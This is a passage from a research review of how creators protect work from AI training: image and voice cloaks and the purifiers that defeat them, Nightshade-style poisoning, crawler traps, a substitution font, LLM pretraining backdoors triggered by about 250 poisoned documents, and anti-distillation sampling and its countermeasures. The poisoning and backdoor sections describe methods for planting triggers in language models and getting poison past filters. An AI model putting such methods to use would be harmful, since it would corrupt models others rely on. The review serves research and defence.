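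The team's main technical objection is that the attack destroys part of the style the trainer wants to copy. The added noise wipes out fine detail, and the enlarging program replaces it with estimates. Art with flat colours loses little, but textured work, faces and high-contrast pictures can lose much of their style along with the cloak. The team first tested its own version of the attack and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

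This objection holds in part. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that flat-shaded art is easier to purify than textured art. This matters for the evidence on Glaze 2.0 because Hönig and colleagues tested that version on only one artist, who draws in a cartoon style. They found that Noisy Upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation, but the result is weak evidence about oil paintings. In the main study, which covered ten varied artists, judges still chose the purified imitation about four times in ten on average, despite the loss of detail. Protection varied widely between artists, and the rate on style for Glaze after Noisy Upscaling ranged from 30% for one living artist to 58% for another.

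The team's earlier complaint about IMPRESS also deserves some credit. Averaging the style and quality results for Glaze gives these figures for the two groups of artists:

| Countermeasure | Five living artists | Five historical artists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 32% |
| IMPRESS++ | 23% | 40% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 38% | 43% |

IMPRESS++ barely helped the trainer copy living artists, much as the Glaze team had said. Noisy Upscaling worked for both groups of artists. The remaining five-point gap between the groups could easily be chance, since each had five artists.

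The larger disagreement is about whether to offer an imperfect tool at all. The Glaze Project reads the paper as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none, and replies that antivirus software and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It argues that artists are being harmed now and understand that they will have to update their tools and cloak their pictures again. In a general account of the tool, it says that legal change could come too late for artists and that it keeps the code private "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks."

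A tool can be useful without being permanent, especially if most imitators won't bother with countermeasures. But the comparison with antivirus software doesn't hold for art that someone has already downloaded, because an update can't change the trainer's copy, as with Fawkes. Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim than the team attributes to them. They warn that artists who trust a weak cloak may publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The worry is realistic, because about half the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey who posted work online had already removed some of it or expected to post less.

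Keeping Glaze's code private hasn't prevented attacks, since Noisy Upscaling needs no knowledge of how Glaze works. The secrecy has made independent testing harder, because Hönig and colleagues could only use the settings in the public program. The evidence for Glaze 2.1 consists mainly of the Glaze team's own sample pictures.

### Newer purifiers and newer cloaks

People training models no longer need a specialized purifier to remove cloaks from images. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave cloaked pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". In one test, they used FLUX, an open generator, to purify 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. An automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh's style in its top three for 1% of imitations without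 purification and 75% with it. The figure was 48% with INSIGHT, an earlier specialized purifier.

Even after FLUX, the classifier's first guess was Van Gogh only 4% of the time, so the copies were less convincing than the headline figure alone would indicate. Van Gogh is also an easy subject, because generators have already learned his style. In a second experiment, human judges compared pictures, but the pictures were of cats. The judges usually preferred cats from a model trained on pictures purified by OpenAI's GPT-4o to cats from a model trained on clean pictures. A model that redraws its input can improve a cat photograph and still lose an artist's brushwork, so the Glaze team's objection about lost detail applies here too.

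Kang and colleagues tested six other cloaking methods on 300 artworks, fine-tuning a separate model on each one. Five people chose the score at which about half of the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. After Noisy Upscaling, the best single method reached that score for only 47% to 55% of artworks, depending on the measure. It therefore kept some value for about half the artworks, but at a noise limit of 18/255, the highest they tried and more than twice the limit Hönig and colleagues had set for Mist.

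Some artworks were hard to protect with any of the six methods. The researchers used this finding to build PATINA, a program that makes a short trial cloak and predicts how well each method will work. Against Noisy Upscaling, PATINA predicted that 48% of the artworks would fall short on one measure of style. At the strongest setting, 33% of those artworks reached the required score, compared with 74% of the others. Hönig and colleagues had complained that artists couldn't tell how vulnerable their own work was. PATINA partly solves this, but only if the artist correctly guesses which purifier the trainer will use.

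### Generators that need no fine-tuning

When Glaze 2 came out, Ben Zhao, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that it focused on Stable Diffusion because there was "no easy way" to imitate an artist with DALL-E 3, Firefly or Gemini. That is less true now, because many generators accept a reference picture along with the prompt and can reuse its contents without fine-tuning. In that case, a cloak has to work on a model that is already trained and processes the picture only once.

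There is little direct evidence on how Glaze performs in this setting. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion 1.5 redo cloaked paintings in an unrelated style. For both Glaze and Mist, the result matched the requested style at least as well as the result from the uncloaked original in 54% to 57% of cases. The cloaks therefore didn't stop the model from reworking the paintings. But the requested style wasn't the artist's own, so the test couldn't show whether cloaking made the artist's style harder to copy.

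A cloak can disrupt a current editor if the protector designs it for that editor. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) targets how an editor looks up details in the reference picture. Its cloaks spread the editor's attention over the whole picture, so the editor can't pick out the relevant parts. They cut the share of successful edits on FLUX.2, an open editor, from 81% to 3%, and also worked on several modified versions of that model.

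Cropping or compressing the pictures weakened VETO considerably. The researchers then designed the cloak to survive such changes and doubled its strength. When they compressed and resized the pictures, roughly as a social network might, edits still succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected pictures. The cloak held up even less well against diffusion purification. Grebe and colleagues left Glaze out because they were comparing protections against direct editing, and they mostly tested changes to scenes and people. It is still largely unknown how well any cloak prevents these editors from imitating an artist.

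Cloaks designed for one model can also lose their effect when a trainer passes the picture through a different one. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) adapted a FLUX model to remove noise and tested it on six cloaks designed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored how much edits of the cloaked photographs differed, as a group, from edits of the clean ones. For Mist, this score fell from 72 to 30 after purification, which took about a minute per picture. JPEG compression lowered it only to 47, and IMPRESS raised it to 94, which again supports the Glaze team's doubts about that method. A trainer can edit a purified copy repeatedly or fine-tune on it.

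### Voice cloaks

Speakers face a similar problem, because a short recording can be enough for a program to clone a voice. AntiFake, a tool from 2023, adds faint noise to a recording so that the cloned voice sounds like somebody else. *De-AntiFake*, a 2025 paper, tested such cloaks against trainers who purify the recording first. Existing purifiers removed much of the noise but left distortions that still made the clones worse. The paper's method adds a second step that uses the sequence of speech sounds in the recording to bring the purified audio closer to natural speech. This restored voice cloning better than the existing purifiers did.

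## Can poisoned data make scraping too costly?

The Chicago group that developed Glaze released Nightshade in 2024. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself, while Glaze is meant to keep one artist's style out of other people's models. Nightshade's developers proposed it as a last defence against scrapers that ignore owners' requests not to take their work. If enough pictures on the web were harmful to train on, a company would have to clean its data, leave those pictures out or pay artists for unaltered copies.

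When the aim is to make scraping too costly, detection isn't always bad for the artist, because a trainer who spots a poisoned picture and throws it away has done what the artist asked. The artist loses if the trainer can easily clean the picture and use it anyway, or if the poison does too little harm to notice. A poisoner here is anyone who plants harmful training data, whether to protect their own work or to cause damage.

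### How Nightshade turns cars into cows

An image generator learns what "car" means from pictures whose captions mention cars. Nightshade corrupts that link. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* outlines the procedure:

1. Choose a concept to damage, such as "car", and an unrelated one, such as "cow".
2. Use an existing generator to make a picture *x*_A of the unrelated concept.
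3. Take a real picture *x* of a car and search for a perturbation that gives it the features of the cow picture:

min over *δ* of Dist( Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*x*_A) ), with a limit on how much the picture visibly changes

The objective has the same form as the one in Fawkes, and Φ is again a surrogate feature extractor. People still see a car, and ordinary classifiers still label the picture as one, so the caption looks correct. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word "car" with the features of a cow.

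A small number of poisoned pictures may be enough, for two reasons. Large generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, but only a small fraction show any particular concept, and the poison only has to outweigh those. Clean pictures of a concept also differ in their captions, composition and features, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's developers chose and altered their pictures to push the model in the same direction. If each poisoned picture therefore had as much influence as 20 clean ones, 50 of them would match 1,000 clean pictures of cars, however many pictures of other things the collection held.

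The developers report that 50 optimised pictures had a high probability of making SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" made pictures of puppies and wolves worse. When they attacked a moderate number of concepts at once, the generator stopped producing meaningful pictures of anything.

These counts cover only pictures that reach training with their noise and captions intact. A poisoner can't control how many of their posted pictures do, and a trainer who expects Nightshade can look for it.

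### LightShed

Anyone can download Nightshade, so a trainer can poison their own pictures and study the result. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used this to build a program that finds the perturbation and removes it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in face cloaks. LightShed works as follows:

1. Run the public tools on clean pictures. This gives pairs of clean and protected pictures, from which the trainer can calculate each perturbation exactly.
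2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. This one learns to suppress the subject of the picture and output only an estimate of the perturbation, *δ̂*.
3. Measure how varied the values in *δ̂* are, and flag the picture if the result exceeds a threshold.
4. Subtract the estimate from the picture, so that *x*_clean = *x* − *δ̂*.

The measure in step 3 is Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of values equal to *i*. For a clean picture, the network should output an almost blank map, and a completely blank map has an entropy of zero. Protective noise has more entropy than a blank map but less than a natural picture, and this regularity makes it learnable. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* found that the noise from both Glaze and Nightshade follows the content of the picture. Applying one tool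 after the other made the noise easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for safety may be helping the trainer detect the protection.

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures poisoned with Nightshade, missing two in 10,000, and flagged no clean ones. If that rate held on the open web, someone who wanted 50 poisoned pictures of cars to get past the detector would have to post about 250,000. Pictures on the web have often been resized and compressed, which might make detection harder, but even at a 99% detection rate, that person would have to post 5,000 pictures instead of 50.

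Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed works against Glaze and several other tools, and that a single trained model can recognise more than one kind of protection. The near-perfect figures apply only to detecting Nightshade. Removal is harder than detection because the cleaned picture has to be good enough to train on. It worked poorly in a later experiment with cat photographs by Pleimling and colleagues, a team that included one of LightShed's developers. They also cleaned Mist-protected pictures with a model that the LightShed team had trained for Mist. In more than 85% of comparisons, judges preferred a generator's pictures when it had learned from unprotected photographs rather than the cleaned ones.

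Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. However, the judges did not significantly prefer pictures from a model trained on unprotected photographs to pictures from one trained on Mist-protected photographs that had not been cleaned. LightShed may have damaged the photographs instead of leaving Mist's noise in place. Either way, LightShed's subtraction step looks much less dependable than its detector.

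A trainer may not need matched pairs of clean and protected images to remove the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether image generators could clean protected photographs of faces well enough for a deepfake program to reproduce the right person. SDXL succeeded for 64% of photographs with only a written prompt, and for 70% after training on matched pairs. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, succeeded for 78% with only a prompt.

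### What the developers say

Artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined 8.8 million times by mid-2025, according to LightShed's project page. The LightShed team presents its work as a call for better tools and shares its code only for research, by email request. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster, a doctoral student there, as saying that artists "are still at risk" even when they use tools like Nightshade. Restricting the code keeps casual imitators from getting a ready-made remover, but a company with its own engineers could build one from the published method.

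The Glaze Project responded to earlier attacks by arguing that an imperfect tool is still useful, as antivirus software is. This argument is stronger for Nightshade than it was for Glaze, because a company that collects billions of pictures has to check all of them, including the great majority that nobody has altered, while someone training a model to imitate one artist has only a few to clean. If the company discards the pictures it flags, Nightshade has in effect enforced the artists' opt-out requests, which the company had ignored.

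The extra cost is probably small, though. Training a generator already means running a large network on every picture, and a detector adds one pass through a smaller network. The company also needs to build only one detector for each version of the tool. Nightshade may discourage small groups that train on whatever they can find more than it discourages the large companies its developers had in mind.

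### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning text seemed harder than poisoning pictures until October 2025. Earlier work had assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large language model would mean millions of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

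The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each standard run used 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger, a short string that rarely occurs elsewhere. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

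To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken writing. These are the results with 250 poisoned documents, with the last column read from the charts that Anthropic published:

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity by the end |
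|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The backdoor worked at every model size, and it affected the smallest model least. With 100 documents, it did not work at any size. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

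### Why a backdoor isn't a loss of ability

This is largely because the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. The model has to learn one new rule, and almost nothing in the other 260 billion tokens contradicts it. Adding clean text lowers the share of poisoned documents but rarely contradicts the rule, so the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Clean text still has some effect. When the researchers gave a model a different backdoor that switched its language from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

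Because the trigger is rare, the fault is also narrow. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally, and the fine-tuned Llama model scored about as well on standard tests as one without poison. Making a model worse at programming in general is much harder, because every bad example competes with all the good code in the training data. If that took 0.1% of the training tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study for the 13-billion-weight model, and about six million for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

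The effect of more general poison is less well understood. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish or French translations of English documents into web text at set rates. It found that a model's sensitivity depended on its size and how far training had progressed, so poisoning may not always take a constant number of documents.

A backdoor could still help a site owner indirectly. Anthropic suggests that someone might put the trigger on particular websites, so that a poisoned model produces gibberish when it retrieves their pages. This would make the pages harder for a chatbot to use, but it wouldn't stop a later model from learning from them. The company running the chatbot could also delete the trigger once anyone noticed it.

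### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data. A real poisoner's text has to be collected by a crawler, extracted from its web page, and kept by filters that remove duplicates and low-quality writing. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The study didn't test whether its backdoors survive this further training, and the researchers call earlier evidence inconclusive.

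Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the main obstacle, since a poisoner who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the poisoner has to commit first. The trainer can then inspect the data and the finished model, the same advantage that let face-recognition systems overcome old cloaks.

Poisoned text can get into training data, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks what happens to text planted on ordinary web pages during crawling, extraction and filtering. Earlier work concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. Most training text comes from general crawls. Searching for suspicious strings won't catch all poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*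 (2026) cites research in which the trigger never appeared explicitly in the training text.

Random tokens are the easiest poison to filter out, because even a small language model assigns them very low probability. Fluent text with wrong facts is much harder to catch, because the filter would have to check the facts. It also takes more work to produce and may do little damage unless many pages repeat the same error.

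### Traps for crawlers

Some site owners try to waste a crawler's time instead. In March 2025, the network company Cloudflare began offering its customers, including those on free plans, a maze of AI-generated pages for unwanted crawlers. The pages look realistic but have nothing to do with the site, and are meant to use up the crawler's computing resources. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) quotes Cloudflare's explanation that blocking a crawler can alert its operator.

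Nepenthes, a program that site owners run themselves, does this more aggressively. It generates an endless series of linked pages and sends each one slowly, so a crawler may never run out of new addresses. A Markov generator writes the text, choosing each word based on which words followed the previous few in some source text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes the result as plausible over short stretches but incoherent overall, so a filter that looks at whole paragraphs should do better than one that checks a few words at a time. The crawler's operator can more easily limit the time and number of pages it allows each site.

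Poison Fountain has the more ambitious aim of making models worse. It launched in January 2026, and its members work for major American AI companies, according to a source who spoke to The Register and was cited by Futurism. Site owners forward a crawler's requests to a central feed, which returns new text each time that resembles technical documentation and computer code but contains errors of meaning. Other programmers have built on the feed. One tool, Miasma, combines it with links that lead back to Miasma, and its maker promises an endless supply of poisoned data that costs the site owner little to run.

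According to The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers*, Poison Fountain was inspired by Anthropic's finding that a few documents are enough to poison a model. That finding gives the project little support, because the documents in the study, by Souly and colleagues, worked by repeating one trigger and one response. Poison Fountain's errors vary, so they don't teach the model any single rule and would have to compete with correct code by volume.

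The feed has the same weakness as Nightshade. *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that anyone can request text from it without identifying themselves, so a trainer can collect thousands of samples and train a filter on them. The errors might be hard to spot in a single document, but a feed that produces all its documents in a similar way may give them a recognisable style.

These tools also differ in which crawlers they catch. Well-behaved crawlers read a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages a site wants them to skip. Poison Fountain returns generated text even when a crawler requests that file, and Nepenthes leaves its maze open to crawlers by default. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for web forums, adds its poisoned pages to the list by default, so the poison reaches only crawlers that ignore the file. This suits deterrence better, because a company can avoid the harm by respecting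 the site's request.

### A font that shows one text and stores another

ShieldFont protects a page's text from scrapers by drawing the original words on screen while the source code contains altered ones. The source might contain "closed", for example, where a visitor reads "open". TechSpot explains that this relies on most large scrapers copying the source code without displaying the page. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* reports that Isaque Seneda and Gabriel Abrucio created the font with the type foundry Playtype, and that it launched in October 2025. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* adds that the font is free and open-source, and that its toolkit works with other typefaces.

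An oblivious trainer would collect fluent but subtly wrong sentences, which are difficult to filter out. An adaptive trainer can get around the protection in two simple ways. One is to render the page and run text recognition on the image, which costs more per page but requires no knowledge of the font. The other is to read the substitution rules from the font file, since a visitor's browser needs them to show the right words. The protection also creates a problem for site owners, because software that reads pages aloud to blind visitors normally works from the stored text and would read out the wrong words.

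### Has any released model got worse?

There is no public evidence that Nightshade, Poison Fountain, ShieldFont or a crawler trap has degraded a released model. Researchers have demonstrated harm in models they poisoned themselves, and the numbers available for the public projects are for downloads or features. There is also no public figure for how much the traps have added to any company's crawling costs.

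Such harm would be hard to see from outside. Companies rarely publish what their crawlers store or what their filters discard, and an image generator may draw one kind of object badly for many other reasons. A site owner could learn a little by planting a harmless invented fact on trapped pages and asking later models about it. A correct answer would show that the text had got through the filters, but not that training on it had made the model worse.

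## Can a model's answers be altered so that a copy learns less?

A company that sells access to a language model has to show customers the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them. In this kind of distillation, the company's model is the teacher and the rival's is the student. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 3% of new problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on traces from three commercial models.

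An anti-distillation perturbation changes the teacher's text so that a student learns less from it. This is harder to do with text than with a photograph, because changing text means choosing different words, and paying customers read the same words as the rival training the student. Protection therefore usually lowers the quality of the teacher's answers.

### Antidistillation sampling

Most later work compares itself with the method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts the probabilities away from tokens that would help a student model learn and towards tokens that would mislead it.

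The company doesn't know which student the rival will train, so it estimates the effect on a surrogate model of its own, which this literature calls a proxy student. Let *θ*_P be the surrogate's weights and *ℓ* its loss on the task the company wants to guard, such as solving maths problems. If the surrogate took one small training step of size *η* on a candidate token, its loss would change by

Δ(token) = *ℓ*( *θ*_P + *η*∇log *p*(token; *θ*_P) ) − *ℓ*(*θ*_P)

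where *p* is the probability the surrogate gives the token after the text so far. A positive Δ means that training on the token would make the surrogate worse at the task. The company wants tokens that have a high Δ and that the teacher would have been fairly likely to write anyway.

Computing Δ directly would take a separate training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a piece of calculus. For a small step, Δ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for the task loss and one for the token's log probability. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of asking how a step towards the token changes the loss, the company can ask how a step that raises the loss changes the token's probability, which is much cheaper to compute:

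1. Before answering any customer, compute the gradient *g* of the surrogate's loss on a held-out set of reasoning traces.
2. Save two copies of the surrogate. Move one slightly along *g*, which makes it worse at the task, and the other slightly against *g*, which makes it better.
3. For each new token, run both copies on the text so far and compare their predictions:

 Δ̂ = [ log *p*( · ; *θ*_P + *εg*) − log *p*( · ; *θ*_P − *εg*) ] / 2*ε*

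4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to

 exp( log *p*( · ; *θ*_T)/*τ* + *λ*Δ̂ )

Here *ε* is the size of the move, *θ*_T is the teacher's weights, *λ* sets the strength of the protection, and *τ* is the temperature, which controls how randomly the teacher picks tokens. A token becomes more likely if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the improved copy does.

In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the surrogate was a Qwen model with 3 billion, and the student was a Llama model with about 3 billion. The surrogate and the student had different designs, as they probably would in practice. On MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, the unprotected teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its traces scored 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost four points left the student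 at 52%. Antidistillation sampling, with the same four-point loss for the teacher, cut the student's score to as low as 40%. With a weaker setting, the teacher went from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%.

The students' loss on the perturbed training traces fell as usual, but their loss on held-out traces rose. Error-maximizing noise in images has a similar effect. The main drawback is the extra computation. The surrogate was about half the teacher's size and had to run twice for every token, which roughly doubled the computation needed to produce an answer.

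In all these tests the trainer used the traces exactly as they came.

### Two opposing tilts

Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the company chooses how to alter its answers and the trainer then chooses which answers to rely on. Suppose each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a value *v*(*x*, *y*), which measures how much training on it would help the student. The game is

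min over *π*_rel of max over *π*_eff of the average of *v*(*x*, *y*), with *y* drawn from *π*_eff

The released distribution *π*_rel gives the probability of each answer from the protected teacher. The effective distribution *π*_eff describes the mix of answers the student trains on, after the trainer weights some more than others. The game sets two limits, both measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The released distribution must stay close to that of the unprotected teacher, *π*_ref, or customers would get bad answers. The effective distribution must stay close to the released one, because this trainer can only select from the answers the company gave out.

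Each side's best reply to the other has a simple form:

*π*_rel(*y*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y*) · e^(−*λv*(*y*))

*π*_eff(*y*) ∝ *π*_rel(*y*) · e^(*ηv*(*y*))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying probabilities by an exponential in this way is called tilting. The company tilts away from valuable answers with strength *λ*, and the trainer tilts back towards them with strength *η*. Antidistillation sampling approximates the company's tilt one token at a time, using gradients to calculate the values.

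Suppose the teacher can give three answers to a question and only answer A would teach the student anything:

| Answer | Value | Unprotected probability | After the company's tilt, *λ* = 1 | After the trainer's tilt, *η* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The company multiplies A's probability by e^(−1), or about 0.37, which gives 0.22. Dividing each of the three numbers by their new total, 0.62, gives the fourth column. The trainer multiplies A's share by e, which exactly cancels the company's factor. A trainer who used a tilt of 2 would raise A's share to 0.80, so the student would see more of the useful answer than it would have from the unprotected teacher.

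This recovery is perfect only if the trainer values the answers as the company does, chooses the right strength, and has enough examples of A. With *λ* = 5, A would make up 1% of released answers, so a trainer with 5,000 answers would have about 50 examples of it. Reweighting could restore A's share to 60%, but the student would be learning mostly from those 50 examples. If the company never released A, reweighting could not recover it.

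Trainers also often collect just one answer per question. They then can't shift weight between answers to the same question, and can only favour the questions whose answers came out well. The trainer that Allouah and colleagues tested works roughly like this, because it compares the traces within each small training batch.

### A cheaper protection based on the same tilt

The gradient calculations in antidistillation sampling are expensive, so Allouah and colleagues also tried a simpler estimate of value. They assumed that an answer is worth copying if the teacher finds it much more likely than a weak student would:

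*v*(*x*, *y*) = log *π*_ref(*y*) − log *π*_stu(*y*)

Putting this into the company's tilt gives

*π*_rel(*y*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y*)^(1−*λ*) · *π*_stu(*y*)^*λ*

This rule is called Product-of-Experts because it multiplies the predictions of two models, the teacher and a weaker surrogate. The company applies it at each token, which takes one run of the surrogate and no gradients. This makes the teacher write more like the surrogate. In the main GSM8K test, *λ* was 0.65, so the surrogate's predictions had more weight than the teacher's.

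### What a trainer recovers by reweighting

The adaptive trainer in *The Distillation Game* reweights existing traces without collecting new ones or rewriting any. At each training step, it computes which change to the student's parameters would most reduce the loss on a held-out set. It then scores each trace by how well training on it would move the parameters in that direction, and gives exponentially more weight to traces with higher scores. A trace that degenerates into one repeated word gets very little weight. The method requires some trustworthy examples for the held-out set and some extra computation.

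Allouah and colleagues used the same three models as Savani and colleagues. MATH is a harder collection of competition problems:

| Problems | Protection | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, reweighted training | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
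| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

Against antidistillation sampling, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 50% in relative terms on both GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, this recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the sampling had removed. Against Product-of-Experts, the gains were 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Reweighting did not help students trained on unprotected traces, so it seems to have worked by undoing the perturbation rather than by improving training in general. The MATH figures are less certain because accuracy was low throughout and varied a good deal between the three runs.

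With the adaptive trainer, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's and the student's GSM8K scores by five points each. A company would have to be very worried about copying to accept this, since every customer would get the worse answers.

Filtering the traces, a cruder countermeasure, recovered far less accuracy. The researchers discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, then trained in the ordinary way. In this test, which used slightly stronger protection, filtering raised the student's accuracy by 3 points for antidistillation sampling and 5 for Product-of-Experts. Reweighting without a filter did better than filtering by 16 and 13 points respectively, so most of the damage was in traces that passed the filter.

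The choice of surrogate also affected the accuracy of the company's own model. When Allouah and colleagues used a surrogate half the size and left the strength of antidistillation sampling unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. After they retuned the strength, the teacher's accuracy returned to 82%, and the student scored 40% with ordinary training and 52% with reweighting.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how readable the traces are. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate whether a reader could identify and check each step, and a person who rated 30 of the traces mostly agreed with it. Traces from Product-of-Experts scored closer to the unprotected teacher's than traces from antidistillation sampling did. In one published example, antidistillation sampling answered a question about empty seats on an aeroplane with a trace that repeated the word "raid" and restated the question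 without solving it. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried the same method on a different teacher and found repetition loops in 10% of responses and no final answer in 19%.

Since a real trainer can combine reweighting with other countermeasures, Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what leaks.

### Rewriting, cutting and disguising the reasoning

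Other methods leave the teacher's word choices alone and edit the finished trace, or steer its style. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. The simplest version only instructs the rewriter to make the trace less useful for training. In the best version, a language model proposes many instructions, the researchers train surrogate students on the traces each instruction produces, and the language model uses the students' scores to propose better instructions.

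The results look much stronger than those of antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues report that on GSM8K, the student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Ma and colleagues explain that the teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the teacher, so a company protecting its best model shouldn't expect the same improvement.

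Allouah and colleagues then looked at the rewritten GSM8K traces that the team had published. The median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 72% of the traces had five words or fewer. If the tests used these traces, the method protected the reasoning mostly by deleting it. The student would learn little, as when it trains on final answers alone, but customers would also have no working to check. The teacher's accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it depends only on the final answer.

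TARS, from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), deletes much less. Hartman and colleagues object that antidistillation sampling visibly damages traces, so a trainer can filter out the bad ones or ask the question again. They look for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. Some of the teacher's attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier text, repeatedly focus on the same few sentences. TARS scores each sentence by the attention it gets from those heads several sentences later, then deletes a limited number of high-scoring ones, starting with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work. It keeps most calculations and facts, as well as the final answer.

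The method assumes that a student picks up the teacher's anchors. To test this, the researchers ranked the sentences in 128 traces by each model's own attention. On MATH, the rank correlation between teacher and student rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards, so most of the agreement was already there. Hartman and colleagues report that TARS hindered distillation for several teachers and students. An obvious weakness is that another model could easily put back sentences like "let me check that", since they carry no information specific to the problem, which is also why a reader can do without them.

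Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the style of the answers instead. They ask the teacher to solve 200 problems normally and again in an odd style, average its internal activations over each set, and take the difference. Adding a scaled version of this difference to the teacher's activations as it answers pushes it towards that style without any instruction in the prompt. For each request, they pick one of four styles at random: thinking aloud in loose prose, beginning with an irrelevant topic, trying a wrong approach before the right one, or writing in dense jargon.

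The method adds just 18% to the time needed for a set of answers, and only 1% of responses lacked a final answer. Its effect is fairly weak. On GSM8K, three students lost roughly 9% to 11% of their accuracy, and the strongest student lost about 6% to 7%. The irrelevant openings did the most harm when used alone, cutting one student's accuracy by 32%.

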